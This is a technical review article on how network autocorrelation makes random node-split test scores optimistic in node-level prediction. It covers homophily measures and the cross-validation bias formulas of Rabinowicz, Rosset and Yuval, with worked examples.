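# Network autocorrelation and optimistic test error in node-level prediction

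## Predicting node labels and what a test score estimates

Node-level prediction means predicting a label or a number for individual nodes of a network, such as the subject of a scientific paper, the function of a protein or the likelihood that a telephone account belongs to a fraudster. A network, or graph, consists of nodes and the links (also called edges) that join some pairs of them. Two linked nodes are neighbours, and a node's degree is its number of links. The label is the property to predict, and features are the other data about each node, such as the words of a paper's abstract. To judge a model, analysts hide the labels of some nodes, have the model predict them, and count the errors. In a network, the resulting error rate can be lower than the model's error rate in use, because linked nodes tend to share a label (homophily) and many nodes with hidden labels are neighbours of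 nodes with visible ones.

Cora, a collection of computer science papers long used to test such models, illustrates the problem. In *Classification in Networked Data*, Macskassy and Provost (2007) used 3,583 of its machine-learning papers, each on one of seven sub-topics, and linked two papers whenever one cited the other. Guessing the most common sub-topic, neural networks, for every paper would be right 29.7 per cent of the time. A random node split assigns nodes to training and test sets by chance, ignoring the links. If it puts nine papers in ten into training, a test paper with three neighbours has a one in a thousand chance (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1) of having none of them in the training set. Papers mostly cite work on their own topic, so simply copying the most common label among the neighbours will often give the right answer without using the paper's text.

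If a share r of the nodes is used for training, a test node of degree d has at least one training neighbour with a probability of about 1 − (1 − r)^d. A small training share therefore does little to isolate test nodes from training nodes in a dense network. One of the 14 industrial datasets in *GraphLand* (Bazhenov, Platonov and Prokhorenkova, 2024) is a network of about 46,500 products from the clothing company H&M, with links between products that the same customers often buy. The median degree is 45. Even if only a tenth of the products are used for training, a product with 45 neighbours has four or five training neighbours on average and less than a 1% chance of having none.

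### The assumption behind a held-out test

Analysts normally divide the labelled nodes into a training set, from which the model learns, a validation set, used to choose between versions of the model, and a test set, used only for the final score. Cross-validation repeats the process with different splits so that every node is tested. *Not All Nodes Are Created Equal* (2026) describes a version for a single network, in which the analyst divides the nodes into k equal groups, or folds, and runs k rounds. Each round uses one fold for testing, an adjacent one for validation and the remaining k − 2 for training. With ten folds, 80 per cent of the nodes are used for training in each round, and a test node with three neighbours has a 99 per cent chance of having at least one of them in the training set.

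All of this comes from settings where the cases are unrelated. In an example from *Data Mining in Social Networks* (Jensen and Neville, 2002), a standard analysis of medical records treats each patient as a separate row of test results and assumes that one patient's disease carries no information about another's. This assumption fails when patients are linked by family ties and shared workplaces. Their diseases then show network autocorrelation, a correlation between the values of one variable on nodes that are linked or close in the network, whatever its cause.

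A held-out score is a sound estimate of future error only if the test cases relate to the training cases as future cases will. Rabinowicz and Rosset's *Cross-Validation for Correlated Data* (2019) gives a criterion for squared error, under which ordinary cross-validation can be biased when a held-out outcome correlates with the training data differently than a future outcome will. *Cross Validation for Correlated Data in Regression and Classification Models* (2025) extends the criterion to any measure of error, including the number of misclassified cases. Correlation between linked nodes therefore does not bias the estimate if future nodes will have as many labelled and similar neighbours as the test nodes had.

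The generalisation error is the trained model's expected error on the nodes it meets in its intended use. The intended use is the prediction task whose error the test score should estimate, including which labelled nodes will be near the ones to predict. Optimism is the generalisation error minus the expected measured test error, so it is positive when the score looks too good. The same network, model and test set can therefore have a different optimism for each intended use.

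The literature on data leakage makes the same distinction. *Network Report* (2022) defines leakage as the use in training of information that one would not expect to have at prediction time. The risk is high in network research because studies often train and test on a single network. *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* (2022) counts dependence between training and test samples as leakage, unless the claim is about a population that has the same dependence. In its example, a model was meant to predict gene mutations in new patients, but researchers tested it on data from patients already in the training set. The same test would have been sound for a claim about further samples from those patients.

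### Filling in, attaching, moving elsewhere

People put node-level models to three broad uses, and the uses differ in how many labelled nodes surround the node in question.

The mildest case is filling in missing labels in the network that supplied the training data. Macskassy and Provost call this within-network classification, and their example is a telephone network in which investigators know some accounts are fraudulent and have not yet assessed others. A random node split can be the right test here, because the formal definition of the task includes a random draw. In *Understanding Generalization in Node and Link Prediction* (2025), the learner receives every input and the labels of a randomly chosen subset, and it has to predict well only on the rest of those inputs, not on a wider population.

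A score from a random split estimates how well a model fills in missing labels in the same network only under two conditions. The labels must be missing more or less at random, which is doubtful if, say, a retailer labels its best sellers by hand and leaves the obscure products to the model. The share of nodes with known labels must also be the same in the test as in use. Macskassy and Provost tested a simple weighted vote among neighbours on twelve networks while varying this share. With 90 per cent of nodes labelled, the vote removed on average 57 per cent of the error that comes from always guessing the most common class. With 10 per cent labelled, it removed 16 per cent. A score measured with 90 per cent of nodes labelled is therefore optimistic for a network where only 10 per cent are.

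Labelling new nodes as they join the network is harder. A newly published paper has references, which may well be labelled, but no citations yet. An old paper that a random split places in the test set has both, so more of its neighbourhood is available. The films in Macskassy and Provost's study raise a similar problem. They linked 1,169 American releases from 1996 to 2001 by shared production company and predicted whether each took more than $2 million in its opening weekend. They chose the training films at random and noted that a test film could be older than a training film. This is fine for completing an archive, but it doesn't match the task of a studio forecasting next month's release, because the test used receipts from films that had not been released at the time of prediction.

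The third use is applying the model to an unlabelled part of the network or to another network. Macskassy and Provost's web data, which cover computer science pages at several universities with a separate network for each, allow a rough calculation of what can happen. One task is to tell students' pages from the rest. Always guessing the more common class at Texas gives an error of 48.8 per cent. When most of the labels were known, the best methods, which used only links and known labels, cut that error by close to 90 per cent, to about 5 per cent.

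If such a method were applied to Cornell with no Cornell labels, it could use only the class balance at Texas, because no Cornell page would have a labelled neighbour at any distance. Pages that do not belong to students are slightly in the majority at Texas, so the method would label every Cornell page as non-student. It would be wrong on the 145 student pages out of 346, an error of 42 per cent. At Wisconsin the error would be 44.5 per cent. The 5 per cent error is a fair forecast for a Texas page whose label is missing, but it is optimistic by about 37 percentage points for Cornell. Macskassy and Provost removed from their test sets every node without a path to a labelled one, but a new, unlabelled network contains only such nodes. A model that also used the words on each page would probably lose less accuracy, since students write about similar things everywhere, but how much less would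 have to be measured.

### Transductive and inductive settings

Papers on graph learning usually describe their experiments with a different pair of terms, transductive and inductive, which specify what is available during training. In the transductive setting, the test nodes and their links are present during training but their labels are not. In the inductive setting, the test nodes and their links are absent until prediction. *Introduction to Graph Neural Networks for Machine Learning Engineers* (2024) illustrates both with a co-author network where each author's label is their main field. An inductive experiment might train on the network of 2000–2004 and test on a separate one covering 2005–2007. A transductive experiment would train on the whole network from 2000 to 2007 and withhold the fields of the test authors.

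The difference is important for graph neural networks, which compute a representation of each node by combining its features with those of its neighbours. *Graph Representation Learning and Its Applications to Integer-valued Parameter Estimation* (2026) explains that, in the transductive setting, this computation includes the features and links of test nodes during training. This is legitimate if the nodes to be predicted in practice will also be available during training, as they are when the task is to fill in missing labels.

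An inductive test can still be lenient. A node that was absent during training may have a dozen labelled neighbours at prediction time, and a model that uses their labels will benefit from them just as it would in a transductive test. Conversely, a whole unlabelled region can remain hard to predict even if its features and links were present during training. Interpreting either kind of score therefore requires knowing what will surround the nodes when the model is used. Bazhenov and colleagues point out that researchers who run inductive tests typically hold out nodes at random, whereas in practice nodes are nearly always missing from training because they did not exist yet.

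### Early history

David Jensen and Jennifer Neville raised the problem in 2002 in relational learning, the branch of machine learning that deals with linked records. They called the independence of cases one of the field's "most enduring and deeply buried assumptions". In *Linkage and Autocorrelation Cause Feature Selection Bias in Relational Learning*, they attached random attributes to 1,383 films and to their studios, directors, producers and actors. An algorithm choosing the best predictor of box-office success should have picked each of the five types about a fifth of the time, but it picked a studio attribute in 74 per cent of trials. Many films share a studio, and films from one studio tend to do similarly well, so the data contained far fewer independent cases than films, and chance patterns among studios looked like real ones. When Jensen and Neville shuffled the success labels,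 the preference almost disappeared.

That experiment concerned the choice of predictors. A companion paper from the same year, *Autocorrelation and Linkage Cause Bias in Evaluation of Relational Learners*, extended the argument to test scores. Körner and Wrobel (2006), in *Bias-free hypothesis evaluation in multirelational domains*, then showed that existing corrections dealt with only one form of the bias. They proposed choosing test sets so that objects seen in training are as likely to appear in testing as they will be in use. For example, if half of next year's films will come from studios in the training data, half of the test films should too.

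Macskassy and Provost observed that a node with a known label in a network serves both as training data and as background knowledge when the model predicts its neighbours' labels. Removing the known labels around every test node discards information that a fraud investigator would have and should use. They also found that the usual practice of keeping test data fully separate does not carry over to within-network learning, so they made the test sets of different runs overlap as little as possible.

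Random node splits remain common, sometimes for a stated reason. *A Systematic Evaluation Protocol of Graph-Derived Signals for Tabular Machine Learning* (2026) randomly assigns 60 per cent of nodes to training, 20 per cent to validation and 20 per cent to testing, while preserving the class proportions. It does this to compare models with and without graph information under identical conditions, without shifts over time. The choice is defensible for that purpose. The study also repeats the evaluation over ten random seeds, which shows how much the scores vary between draws. Repetition cannot reveal optimistic bias, however, because every draw scatters training nodes around the test nodes in the same way.

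## How similar neighbours are and how to measure it

Whether a random node split inflates the test score depends partly on how much a test node's neighbours reveal about its label, and so on how similar linked nodes are. This similarity varies widely, even between two labels on the same network, and some popular measures of it are misleading.

### Why linked nodes are alike

Linked nodes can be alike because similar nodes link to each other, because one influences the other, or because both have the same surroundings. *Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies* (Shalizi and Thomas, 2010) illustrates these causes with two friends, Ian and Joey, who both jump off a bridge. They may be friends because both enjoy jumping off bridges, Joey may have inspired Ian, or the bridge may be collapsing, which makes jumping the safer choice. Influence and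 shared surroundings also affect road networks, where a jam on one stretch of road backs up into the next and a snowstorm slows both. Sociologists often reserve the word homophily for the choice of similar contacts, but here it means similarity between linked nodes, whatever its cause.

Observational data often cannot separate these causes. Suppose researchers know who is friends with whom and what everyone weighed on two dates, but some unrecorded trait affects both whom people befriend and what they weigh. Because friends tend to share the trait, Joey's earlier weight is a clue to his friend Ian's trait, which affects Ian's later weight. Joey's earlier weight will therefore predict Ian's later weight even if neither friend affects the other, and even after controlling for Ian's earlier weight.

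The example resembles a real dispute. The Framingham Heart Study has followed residents of a Massachusetts town since 1948, and Nicholas Christakis and James Fowler used its records of social ties to argue that obesity spreads between friends. Part of their argument relied on one-sided friendships. If Ian names Joey as a friend but Joey does not name Ian, influence should run mainly from Joey to Ian, whereas a shared cause should affect both alike. Shalizi and Thomas simulated a network with no influence and still found such an asymmetry. They conclude that separating influence from people's choice of similar friends requires either strong mathematical assumptions or a record of the traits that drive friendships or outcomes. *Challenges to estimating contagion effects from observational data* (2017) adds that such records are expensive and that existing network data are very unlikely to contain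 them.

An analyst who only wants to fill in missing labels doesn't need to know why neighbours are alike, because a neighbour's label is equally informative whatever the cause. The cause matters more when the model is applied to another network. In another of Shalizi and Thomas's simulations, a behaviour that spread by imitation became strongly correlated with a lasting trait that had no effect on it. A model trained on that network would learn to rely on the trait, but in another network the behaviour could just as well have become common among people without the trait.

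### Counting links between like nodes

The simplest measure is edge homophily, the share of links that join two nodes with the same label:

h_edge = (links joining nodes with the same label) / (all links)

Suppose a single link joins two triangles, with the three nodes of one triangle labelled A and the three of the other labelled B. Six of the network's seven links join nodes with the same label, so edge homophily is 6/7, or about 0.86.

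Edge homophily doesn't account for how many links would join nodes of the same class by chance. Mironov and Prokhorenkova (2024), in *Revisiting Graph Homophily Measures*, consider 100 nodes linked at random, regardless of class. If the two classes are equal in size, the expected edge homophily is 0.5. If 98 nodes are in one class and two in the other, it is 0.96. A real two-class benchmark called questions, with 48,921 nodes, has an edge homophily of 0.84, but almost all of that comes from the imbalance between the classes.

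Adjusted homophily subtracts the share expected by chance and rescales the result so that a network with only same-label links scores 1:

h_adj = (h_edge − Σ p_k²) / (1 − Σ p_k²)

Here p_k is the share of all link ends that belong to nodes of class k. If link ends were paired at random, both ends of a link would belong to class k with a probability of about p_k², so the sum of p_k² over all classes gives the expected share of same-label links. In the two triangles, each class has 7 of the 14 link ends, so the expected share is 1/4 + 1/4 = 1/2, and adjusted homophily is (6/7 − 1/2) / (1/2) = 5/7, or about 0.71. Adjusted homophily for the questions benchmark is 0.02.

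In *Characterizing Graph Datasets for Node Classification*, Platonov, Babenko and colleagues (2022) recommended this measure and noted that network scientists already knew it as the assortativity coefficient. In *Mixing patterns in networks*, Newman had applied it to a 1992 survey of heterosexual partnerships in San Francisco. About 74 per cent of the partnerships were between people of the same racial or ethnic group, compared with the 31 per cent expected by chance, which gives a coefficient of 0.62.

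The two camps disagree about the bottom of the scale. If no link joins like nodes, adjusted homophily is negative, but its value depends on the classes: −0.5 for three linked nodes with three different labels, −0.33 for four nodes with four. Newman considered this appropriate, since random linking among many classes mostly pairs unlike nodes anyway. Mironov and Prokhorenkova regard it as a defect. They also object that, at low values, removing a link between unlike nodes can lower the score. Their alternative, unbiased homophily, is

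h_unb = Σ (√(c_kk c_ll) − c_kl) / Σ (√(c_kk c_ll) + c_kl)

where both sums run over pairs of different classes k and l, c_kk is the share of links inside class k, and c_kl is half the share of links between k and l. Under random linking the two terms of each difference are equal and the measure is 0. It is 1 when every link joins like nodes and −1 when none does. A network in which only one class has internal links also scores −1, but this is rare in real data. For the two triangles it is again 5/7. No measure has all the properties they ask for on a directed network, such as one of citations, so analysts usually drop the directions.

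The choice of measure can change which network looks more homophilous. Mironov and Prokhorenkova drew 1,000 pairs of molecules from a chemical dataset, with atoms as nodes and atom types as labels. Edge homophily and adjusted homophily were both higher for the same molecule in 73 per cent of pairs. Some papers now report both measures, including *Beyond Fixed Features*, a 2026 paper on how neural networks handle dissimilar neighbours.

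### Numeric targets and Moran's I

None of these formulas suits a numeric target such as a price, because two linked products rarely have exactly the same price. Newman's coefficient has a numeric version, the ordinary Pearson correlation between the values at the two ends of each link. It is 0.57 for the ages of 1,141 American couples at marriage. The other common choice, Moran's I, comes from the statistics of maps:

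I = (N / W) × Σ w_ij (x_i − x̄)(x_j − x̄) / Σ (x_i − x̄)²

N is the number of nodes, x_i is the value at node i, x̄ is the mean, w_ij is 1 if i and j are linked and 0 if not, and W is the sum of all the w_ij. Coding the labels of the two triangles as +1 and −1 gives a mean of 0. Each same-label link adds 1 in each direction, and the link joining the triangles subtracts 1 in each direction, so the sum in the numerator is 10 and I is (6/14) × (10/6) = 5/7.

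The value of I depends on the choice of weights. Many analysts divide each node's weights by its degree, so that I compares a node with the average of its neighbours. This gives I = 7/9 for the two triangles. Arthur (2024), in *Correlation and Autocorrelation of Data on Complex Networks*, warns that I is of little use on very dense networks, because each node's neighbours include much of the network and their averages hardly differ. If every pair of nodes is linked, I equals −1/(N − 1) whatever the values are. With more than two unordered categories, the numbers assigned to them are arbitrary, so *Testing for Network and Spatial Autocorrelation* (2017) proposes a version of the statistic for categories.

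The usual way to test whether a value of I could be chance is to shuffle the values among the nodes many times and recompute I each time. Arthur also rewires the links at random while keeping each node's degree, which suits networks whose links could easily have been different. Three As and three Bs can be placed on the two triangles in 20 ways, and only two of these reach 5/7, so even this perfect sorting has a one in ten chance of arising at random.

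All the chance-corrected measures agree on the two triangles because the classes have equal size and equal numbers of link ends. Platonov and colleagues constructed a graph that shows how much these measures can differ. It has four red nodes, all linked to one another, and each red node is also linked to three blue nodes that have no other links.

| Measure | Two triangles | Red core with blue neighbours |
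|---|---|---|
| Edge homophily | 0.86 | 0.33 |
| Adjusted homophily | 0.71 | −0.50 |
| Unbiased homophily | 0.71 | −1.00 |
| Moran's I (unscaled weights) | 0.71 | 0.33 |

The red nodes are a quarter of all nodes but hold two thirds of the link ends. Adjusted homophily bases its chance level on link ends, so many links between red nodes are expected, and the network has fewer than that. Moran's I uses a mean over nodes, most of which are blue, so the same links count as more clustering than expected. Unbiased homophily is at its minimum, even though a third of the links join nodes of the same colour, because only the red class has links between its own nodes.

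### Neighbours can be informative without being alike

A model can also learn from neighbours that differ in a regular way. In a dating network where nearly every link joins a man and a woman, adjusted homophily for sex is close to −1, but a partner's sex still predicts a person's own almost perfectly. Platonov and colleagues therefore proposed label informativeness, the share of the uncertainty about a node's label that disappears once one neighbour's label is known. It equals I(y, y′)/H(y), where H(y) is the entropy of the label at one end of a random link and I(y, y′) is the mutual information between the labels at its two ends. It is 0 if the labels are independent and 1 if either determines the other.

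They tested the measure on synthetic networks with four classes, varying homophily and informativeness separately. Across more than 20,000 runs of GraphSAGE, a standard graph neural network, accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.93 with informativeness and 0.05 with adjusted homophily. Low homophily therefore doesn't guarantee that a random split is harmless, although most of the real low-homophily benchmarks they examined also had informativeness near zero.

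Bazhenov and colleagues measured how alike linked nodes are in the 14 GraphLand tasks. Across the seven classification tasks, unbiased homophily ranges from 0.10 to 0.98. It is lowest for predicting which workers on a crowdsourcing platform had been banned, in a network that links workers who did the same task, and highest for predicting the home region of users of the social network Pokec. Across the seven numeric tasks, Newman's correlation ranges from −0.41 for the views that Twitch streamers receive to 0.74 for travel speeds on a city's road segments.

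How similar neighbours are depends on the label as much as on the network. Three of the tasks use the same graph of nearly three million websites, but unbiased homophily is 0.55 for a site's topic and 0.32 for whether the site is fraudulent, while the correlation for visitor numbers is −0.21. Bazhenov and colleagues caution against comparing unbiased homophily with other measures. For example, the 2,708-paper version of Cora that most current benchmarks use has an unbiased homophily of 0.92 and an adjusted homophily of 0.77.

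### How far the similarity reaches

Similarity usually extends beyond direct neighbours. Lee and Ogburn (2019), in *Network Dependence Can Lead to Spurious Associations and Invalid Inference*, expect both shared traits and direct influence to produce correlations that weaken as nodes get more links apart. Analysts measure how quickly this happens by computing Moran's I separately for pairs one link apart, two links apart, and so on. In the two triangles, Moran's I is 5/7 for pairs one link apart and −1 for pairs two or three links apart, because every unlinked pair has one node in each triangle.

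In real networks, correlation tends to fall more gradually with distance. *intensitynet* (2022), which describes software for analysing events on networks, gives an example from Chicago in which the correlation between the rates of events at two nodes is 0.47 at one link, 0.22 at two, 0.18 at three, 0.10 at four and 0.03 at five. The drop can be much sharper, as in one of the 16 networks covered by *Correlation distances in social networks* (2022), a network of 1,461 network scientists in which the correlation between nodes' degrees fell from 0.46 at one link to −0.03 at two. Correlation in a label such as research topic may well extend over more links than correlation in degree.

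A correlation that extends the same number of links can cover most of one network and only a small part of another. In GraphLand's H&M product network, two products are 2.45 links apart on average, so a correlation that extends three links covers most of the catalogue. In GraphLand's larger road network, the average distance is 194 links, so the same correlation covers only a few streets.

### What the features leave unexplained

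High autocorrelation in the labels does not by itself make a test score optimistic. Suppose the target is y_i = f(x_i) + u_i, where x_i is the node's feature vector, f is a relationship that also holds where the model will be used, and u_i is everything else. The correlation that matters for testing is between the u_i of nearby nodes. If the features account for all the similarity between neighbours, the u_i of linked nodes are unrelated, and a neighbour's label adds nothing for a model that already knows f. For example, two linked papers may share a topic, but if the words of each abstract determine its topic, the link adds no further information about it.

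*Autocorrelation and Relational Learning* (Neville, Şimşek and Jensen, 2004) describes two ways such correlation arises. Neighbours may share a disturbance that the features do not record, such as a storm that affects part of a region, or the target itself may pass along links, as when polluted ground water seeps into the next plot. Either way, a regression on the features alone leaves similar residuals (actual minus predicted values) at neighbouring nodes, and Moran's I of those residuals is a standard check.

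Residuals on nodes far from the training data give a better picture of what the features explain than residuals on the training nodes or on test nodes close to them. A flexible model can fit its training data almost perfectly, which leaves almost no residuals to test. Residuals on nearby test nodes can mislead when the features encode position. GraphLand's road data, for example, include the coordinates of each segment, and with a random split a model can use them to estimate speeds from nearby training segments without using any links. Its errors on the test segments may then look unrelated to one another, even though the coordinates would be of little help in another city.

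### Hubs and the choice of features

Nodes that share a hub can also be alike, even if they are not directly linked. In Jensen and Neville's film data, films link to directors, studios, producers and actors but not to each other. For each type of shared connection, Jensen and Neville measured the association between connected films in whether each took more than $2 million in its opening weekend. The coefficient, which runs from 0 to 1, was 0.65 for films with the same director, 0.47 for the same studio, 0.41 for the same producer and 0.17 for the same actor.

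Jensen and Neville also measured concentrated linkage, the extent to which many nodes link to a few hubs. If each film has one studio, this measure equals the number of films minus the number of studios, divided by the number of films. With 128 studios, that gives 0.91. The figure was 0.23 for directors, since most had few films in the data, and 0.01 for actors. Such hubs are also common in other data. Nearly all the banking and chemical companies they studied used one of seven accounting firms.

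Concentrated linkage and autocorrelation together explain their algorithm's preference for random studio attributes. If a coin is tossed for each studio and two or three large, successful studios happen to get heads, the coin looks like a strong predictor of box-office success. Scores for studio attributes therefore vary more from one set of tosses to the next, and an algorithm that picks the highest score will tend to pick the type of attribute whose scores vary most. The algorithm chose director attributes in only 6 per cent of trials, despite the stronger correlation between films by the same director, because few directors had enough films to produce such variation.

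Lee and Ogburn describe the general form of this error, in which two unrelated variables can appear associated if both are similar among nearby nodes. This error is hard to correct. Jensen and Neville resampled the links to estimate how much each score varied, and tried ranking attributes by the lower end of each score's plausible range. They also tried grouping attributes with indistinguishable scores and ranking within groups by variance. Neither method significantly improved the rankings.

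## Why the measured error comes out too low

Nodes in the same part of a network often share influences that their features do not capture. These influences shift the training labels, so a model trained on those labels makes predictions that are shifted in the same direction as the labels of nearby test nodes. This lowers the measured error, but it lowers the error in the intended use only if the nodes there share the same influences as the training nodes. Rabinowicz and Rosset used this observation to derive a formula for the bias of cross-validation.

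### Squared error, step by step

Let y be the label of a held-out node and ŷ the prediction of a model trained on the other nodes. The expected squared error has four parts:

E(y − ŷ)² = Var(y) + Var(ŷ) + (E y − E ŷ)² − 2 Cov(y, ŷ)

The variances measure how much the labels and the predictions vary. The third part is the squared difference between the average label and the average prediction. The covariance, Cov(y, ŷ), measures how much the labels and predictions vary together, and a larger covariance lowers the error.

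The same equation applies to a node in the intended use. Suppose the labels have the same mean and variance there as in the test, and so do the predictions. The first three parts are then equal in both settings. Subtracting the test error from the error in use leaves only the covariances:

optimism = 2 Cov_test(y, ŷ) − 2 Cov_use(y, ŷ)

In cross-validation, the test covariance is an average over all held-out nodes.

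Any useful model produces covariance between labels and predictions, so covariance alone is not a fault. A model trained on abstracts will predict "neural networks" more often for papers on neural networks, and it will do so equally well for future papers if abstracts keep the same relation to topics. This part of the covariance is the same in the test and in use, so it cancels when the two errors are compared. Rabinowicz and Rosset therefore compute the covariance with the features held fixed and then average over the features. The remaining covariance comes from the part of the label that the features don't explain.

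Many methods, including ridge regression and kernel regression, predict with a weighted sum of the training labels, ŷ = Σ h_j y_j, where the weights h_j do not depend on the labels. For these methods the formula becomes

optimism = 2 Σ h_j [Cov_test(y_j, y) − Cov_use(y_j, y)]

again averaged over the test nodes. A training node j adds to the optimism if the model gives it a positive weight and its label has a higher covariance with the test node's label than with the label of a future node. Neighbours that differ in a regular way can have the same effect. Their covariance with the test node is negative, but a model that has learned the pattern gives them negative weights, and the product is positive.

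### An example with communities

Suppose the labels are numbers with mean 0 and variance 1. The labels of two nodes in the same community have correlation ρ = 0.5, and the labels of nodes in different communities are uncorrelated. There are no features. The model takes k = 5 training nodes from one community and predicts the mean of their labels.

The variance of this mean is ρ + (1 − ρ)/k = 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.6. The label of a test node in the same community has a covariance of 0.5 with each of the five labels, and so with their mean. The expected squared error is 1 + 0.6 − 2 × 0.5 = 0.6, or (1 − ρ)(1 + 1/k) in general. The label of a test node in another community has zero covariance with the mean, so the expected squared error is 1 + 0.6 = 1.6, or 1 + ρ + (1 − ρ)/k in general.

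A random node split places test nodes in the same communities as training nodes and gives a measured error of 0.6. If the model is meant to predict nodes in new communities, the generalisation error is 1.6 and the optimism is 2ρ = 1. More training nodes from the same community do not reduce the optimism. With 500 of them instead of five, the errors would be 0.501 and 1.501.

The bias also leads to the wrong choice of model. Always predicting the overall mean, 0, gives an error of 1 in every community. Predicting the community mean gives an error of 0.6 under the random split, so it looks better, but it does worse than the overall mean in a new community. This reversal happens whenever ρ is greater than 1/(k + 1), which is only 1/6 for five training nodes.

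Tuning on a random split does not solve the problem. An analyst might shrink the community mean towards 0 by multiplying it by a weight, and choose the weight with the lowest test error. That weight is 5/6, but the best weight for new communities is 0.

| Prediction | Error in the same community | Error in a new community | Optimism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of five training nodes | 0.60 | 1.60 | 1.00 |
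| The same mean times 5/6 | 0.58 | 1.42 | 0.83 |
| Overall mean | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |

Real uses often fall between these extremes. If four in ten future nodes belong to new communities and the model still predicts them from five unrelated nodes, the community mean's average error is 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 1.6 = 1, no better than the overall mean's. The new nodes may also be partly related to the training nodes, as pages from a new department might be if the training data includes other pages from the same university. If their correlation with the training nodes is 0.2, the error is 1.6 − 2 × 0.2 = 1.2 and the optimism is 0.6.

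Rabinowicz and Rosset compare their formula with Bradley Efron's 1986 formula for models scored on their own training data. Efron's optimism is also twice a covariance, but in his setting the labels used to predict a node include its own. In the community example, scoring the mean of five nodes on those same five nodes gives an error of 0.4. Holding nodes out at random raises the measured error to 0.6, but the error in a new community is 1.6. The random split therefore removes only 0.2 of the total optimism of 1.2, because the remaining members of the community still carry much of the information in the held-out label.

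### Models that never look at neighbours

A model can benefit from shared influences even if it predicts from features alone. Rabinowicz and Rosset simulated observations in clusters of 50 and fitted generalised least squares, a form of regression that allows for correlated errors but does not estimate each cluster's own effect. Cross-validation still underestimated the error on new clusters, because the training labels contained the cluster effects and the fitted coefficients partly reflected them. The bias shrank as the number of clusters rose from six to ten, since each cluster then had less influence on the coefficients.

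They also tried an intermediate case, in which the future observations came from known clusters but from new groups within them. They compared the regression with a mixed model, which estimates each cluster's effect and adds it to the prediction. Cross-validation was too optimistic for both, and more so for the mixed model. Rabinowicz and Rosset stress that whether cross-validation is biased depends on how the data relate to the intended use, not on the algorithm. The size of the bias does depend on the algorithm, and the bias is zero for a model that always predicts the same number.

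Rabinowicz and Rosset's retail data show how this affects the choice of features. The data contain 737,577 Black Friday purchases by 5,891 customers, and the task was to predict how much a new customer would spend on an item. The researchers trained three models on all the purchases of 100 random customers, tested them on 900 others, and repeated this 50 times. The simplest model, which used only the product category, had the lowest error on new customers, but ordinary cross-validation chose a model that also used personal details such as age, gender and marital status.

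With only 100 customers, details such as age, sex and marital status partly identify individuals. If a few heavy spenders happen to be unmarried men in their thirties, a model can learn that this group spends a lot. This helps it predict the same customers' other purchases, but not those of new customers. Jensen and Neville's random studio attributes looked useful for much the same reason.

### Counting misclassified nodes

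Squared error is not the usual score for labels such as a paper's topic. Yuval and Rosset (2025), in *Cross Validation for Correlated Data in Classification Models*, extended the approach to yes-or-no labels. An expanded version, *Cross Validation for Correlated Data in Regression and Classification Models*, covers every loss (the penalty for predicting ŷ when the label is y) of the form

L(y, ŷ) = L1(ŷ) − L2(ŷ)·y + L3(y)

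For squared error, L1 is ŷ², L2 is 2ŷ and L3 is y². The derivation follows the same steps as before. L1 involves only the prediction and L3 only the label, so their averages cancel if predictions and labels each have the same distribution in the test and in use. The average of the middle term is the product of two averages, which also cancels, plus a covariance. This leaves

optimism = Cov_test(L2(ŷ), y) − Cov_use(L2(ŷ), y)

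The 0-1 loss counts an error as 1 and a correct answer as 0. When both y and ŷ are either 0 or 1, it equals

y(1 − ŷ) + (1 − y)ŷ = ŷ − (2ŷ − 1)·y

so L1 is ŷ, L2 is 2ŷ − 1 and L3 is 0. The constant in L2 has no effect on the covariance, and the optimism is again twice the difference between the covariances of ŷ and y. The agreement with squared error is no accident, because (y − ŷ)² is also 1 for a mistake and 0 otherwise when both values are 0 or 1.

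Suppose two classes, labelled 0 and 1, are equally common, linked nodes share a class 80 per cent of the time, and the model predicts a node's label by copying that of one training neighbour. Both labels are 1 with probability 0.4, so their covariance is 0.4 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.15. If the model has to copy from an unrelated node when deployed, the covariance there is 0 and the optimism is 2 × 0.15 = 0.3, which matches the rise in error from 20 to 50 per cent.

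Any loss on a yes-or-no label fits the form, because y takes only two values and L(y, ŷ) equals L(0, ŷ) − [L(0, ŷ) − L(1, ŷ)]·y. For cross-entropy, which scores predicted probabilities and penalises confident mistakes heavily, L2 is the log-odds, log(ŷ/(1 − ŷ)). This grows without limit in magnitude as the prediction becomes more certain, so optimism can be large for confident models. If the model in the example gives a probability of 0.9 to the class of the copied neighbour, its cross-entropy is 0.54 in the test and 1.20 when the neighbour is unrelated. A model that always predicts 0.5 scores 0.69 in both cases.

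With more than two classes, the same steps apply to each class. The error rate is 1 minus the probability that label and prediction are the same class, which is a sum over the classes. The optimism is therefore the sum, over the classes, of the difference between the test and use covariances of two indicators, one for whether the node belongs to the class and one for whether the model predicts it. The formula does not apply directly to the area under the ROC curve, a common measure of how well a model ranks positive cases above negative ones, because that area is not an average over single cases. Yuval and Rosset instead apply the formula to the true and false positive rates from which the curve is built.

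In their simulations, each training set had 110 cases with yes-or-no labels. The cases belonged to ten groups of one kind and five of another, and cases in the same group shared a random effect. Ten features influenced the label, and the three models used two, seven or all ten of them. When future cases had new group effects, ordinary cross-validation ranked the models by cross-entropy in exactly the reverse of the correct order.

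### When the bias is zero

Cross-validation is unbiased if the held-out node and the training data have the same joint distribution as a future node and the training data. Each held-out prediction then has the same expected loss as a future prediction, and averaging the held-out losses preserves that expectation. This holds for any loss and any algorithm. Rabinowicz and Rosset reduce the condition to a requirement that the held-out label and the future label have the same distribution, given the same features and training data.

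This condition does not require the nodes to be independent. In the community example, the correlation of 0.5 is harmless if the task is to fill in missing labels in communities that already have five labelled nodes. The random split measures an error of 0.6, which is the error the model will make on that task. Holding out whole communities would give 1.6, overestimating the error by 1.

Rabinowicz and Rosset give the example of mapping a region's climate from measurements at randomly chosen places. If the aim is to fill in the map between those places, ordinary cross-validation is unbiased even though nearby places have similar climates, because the unmeasured points lie among the measured ones just as the held-out points do. But cross-validation is biased if the aim is to predict next year's map from this year's data, because places measured in the same year share conditions that will have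 changed by the next.

Rabinowicz and Rosset argue that dependence between training and test data matters only if it differs from the dependence between the training data and the data the model will be used on. They wrote partly against the view that correlated data always rule out ordinary cross-validation, which they call a misconception. One of the works they cite for that view is a review for ecologists by Roberts, Bahn and colleagues (2017), *Cross-validation strategies for data with temporal, spatial, hierarchical, or phylogenetic structure*. The review describes independence between training and evaluation data as the central assumption of data splitting and recommends that "block cross-validation be used wherever dependence structures exist", which means holding out whole areas, periods or groups. Rabinowicz and Rosset add that blocking can itself introduce bias, because it often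 discards training data and can force the model to predict outside the range it has learned from.

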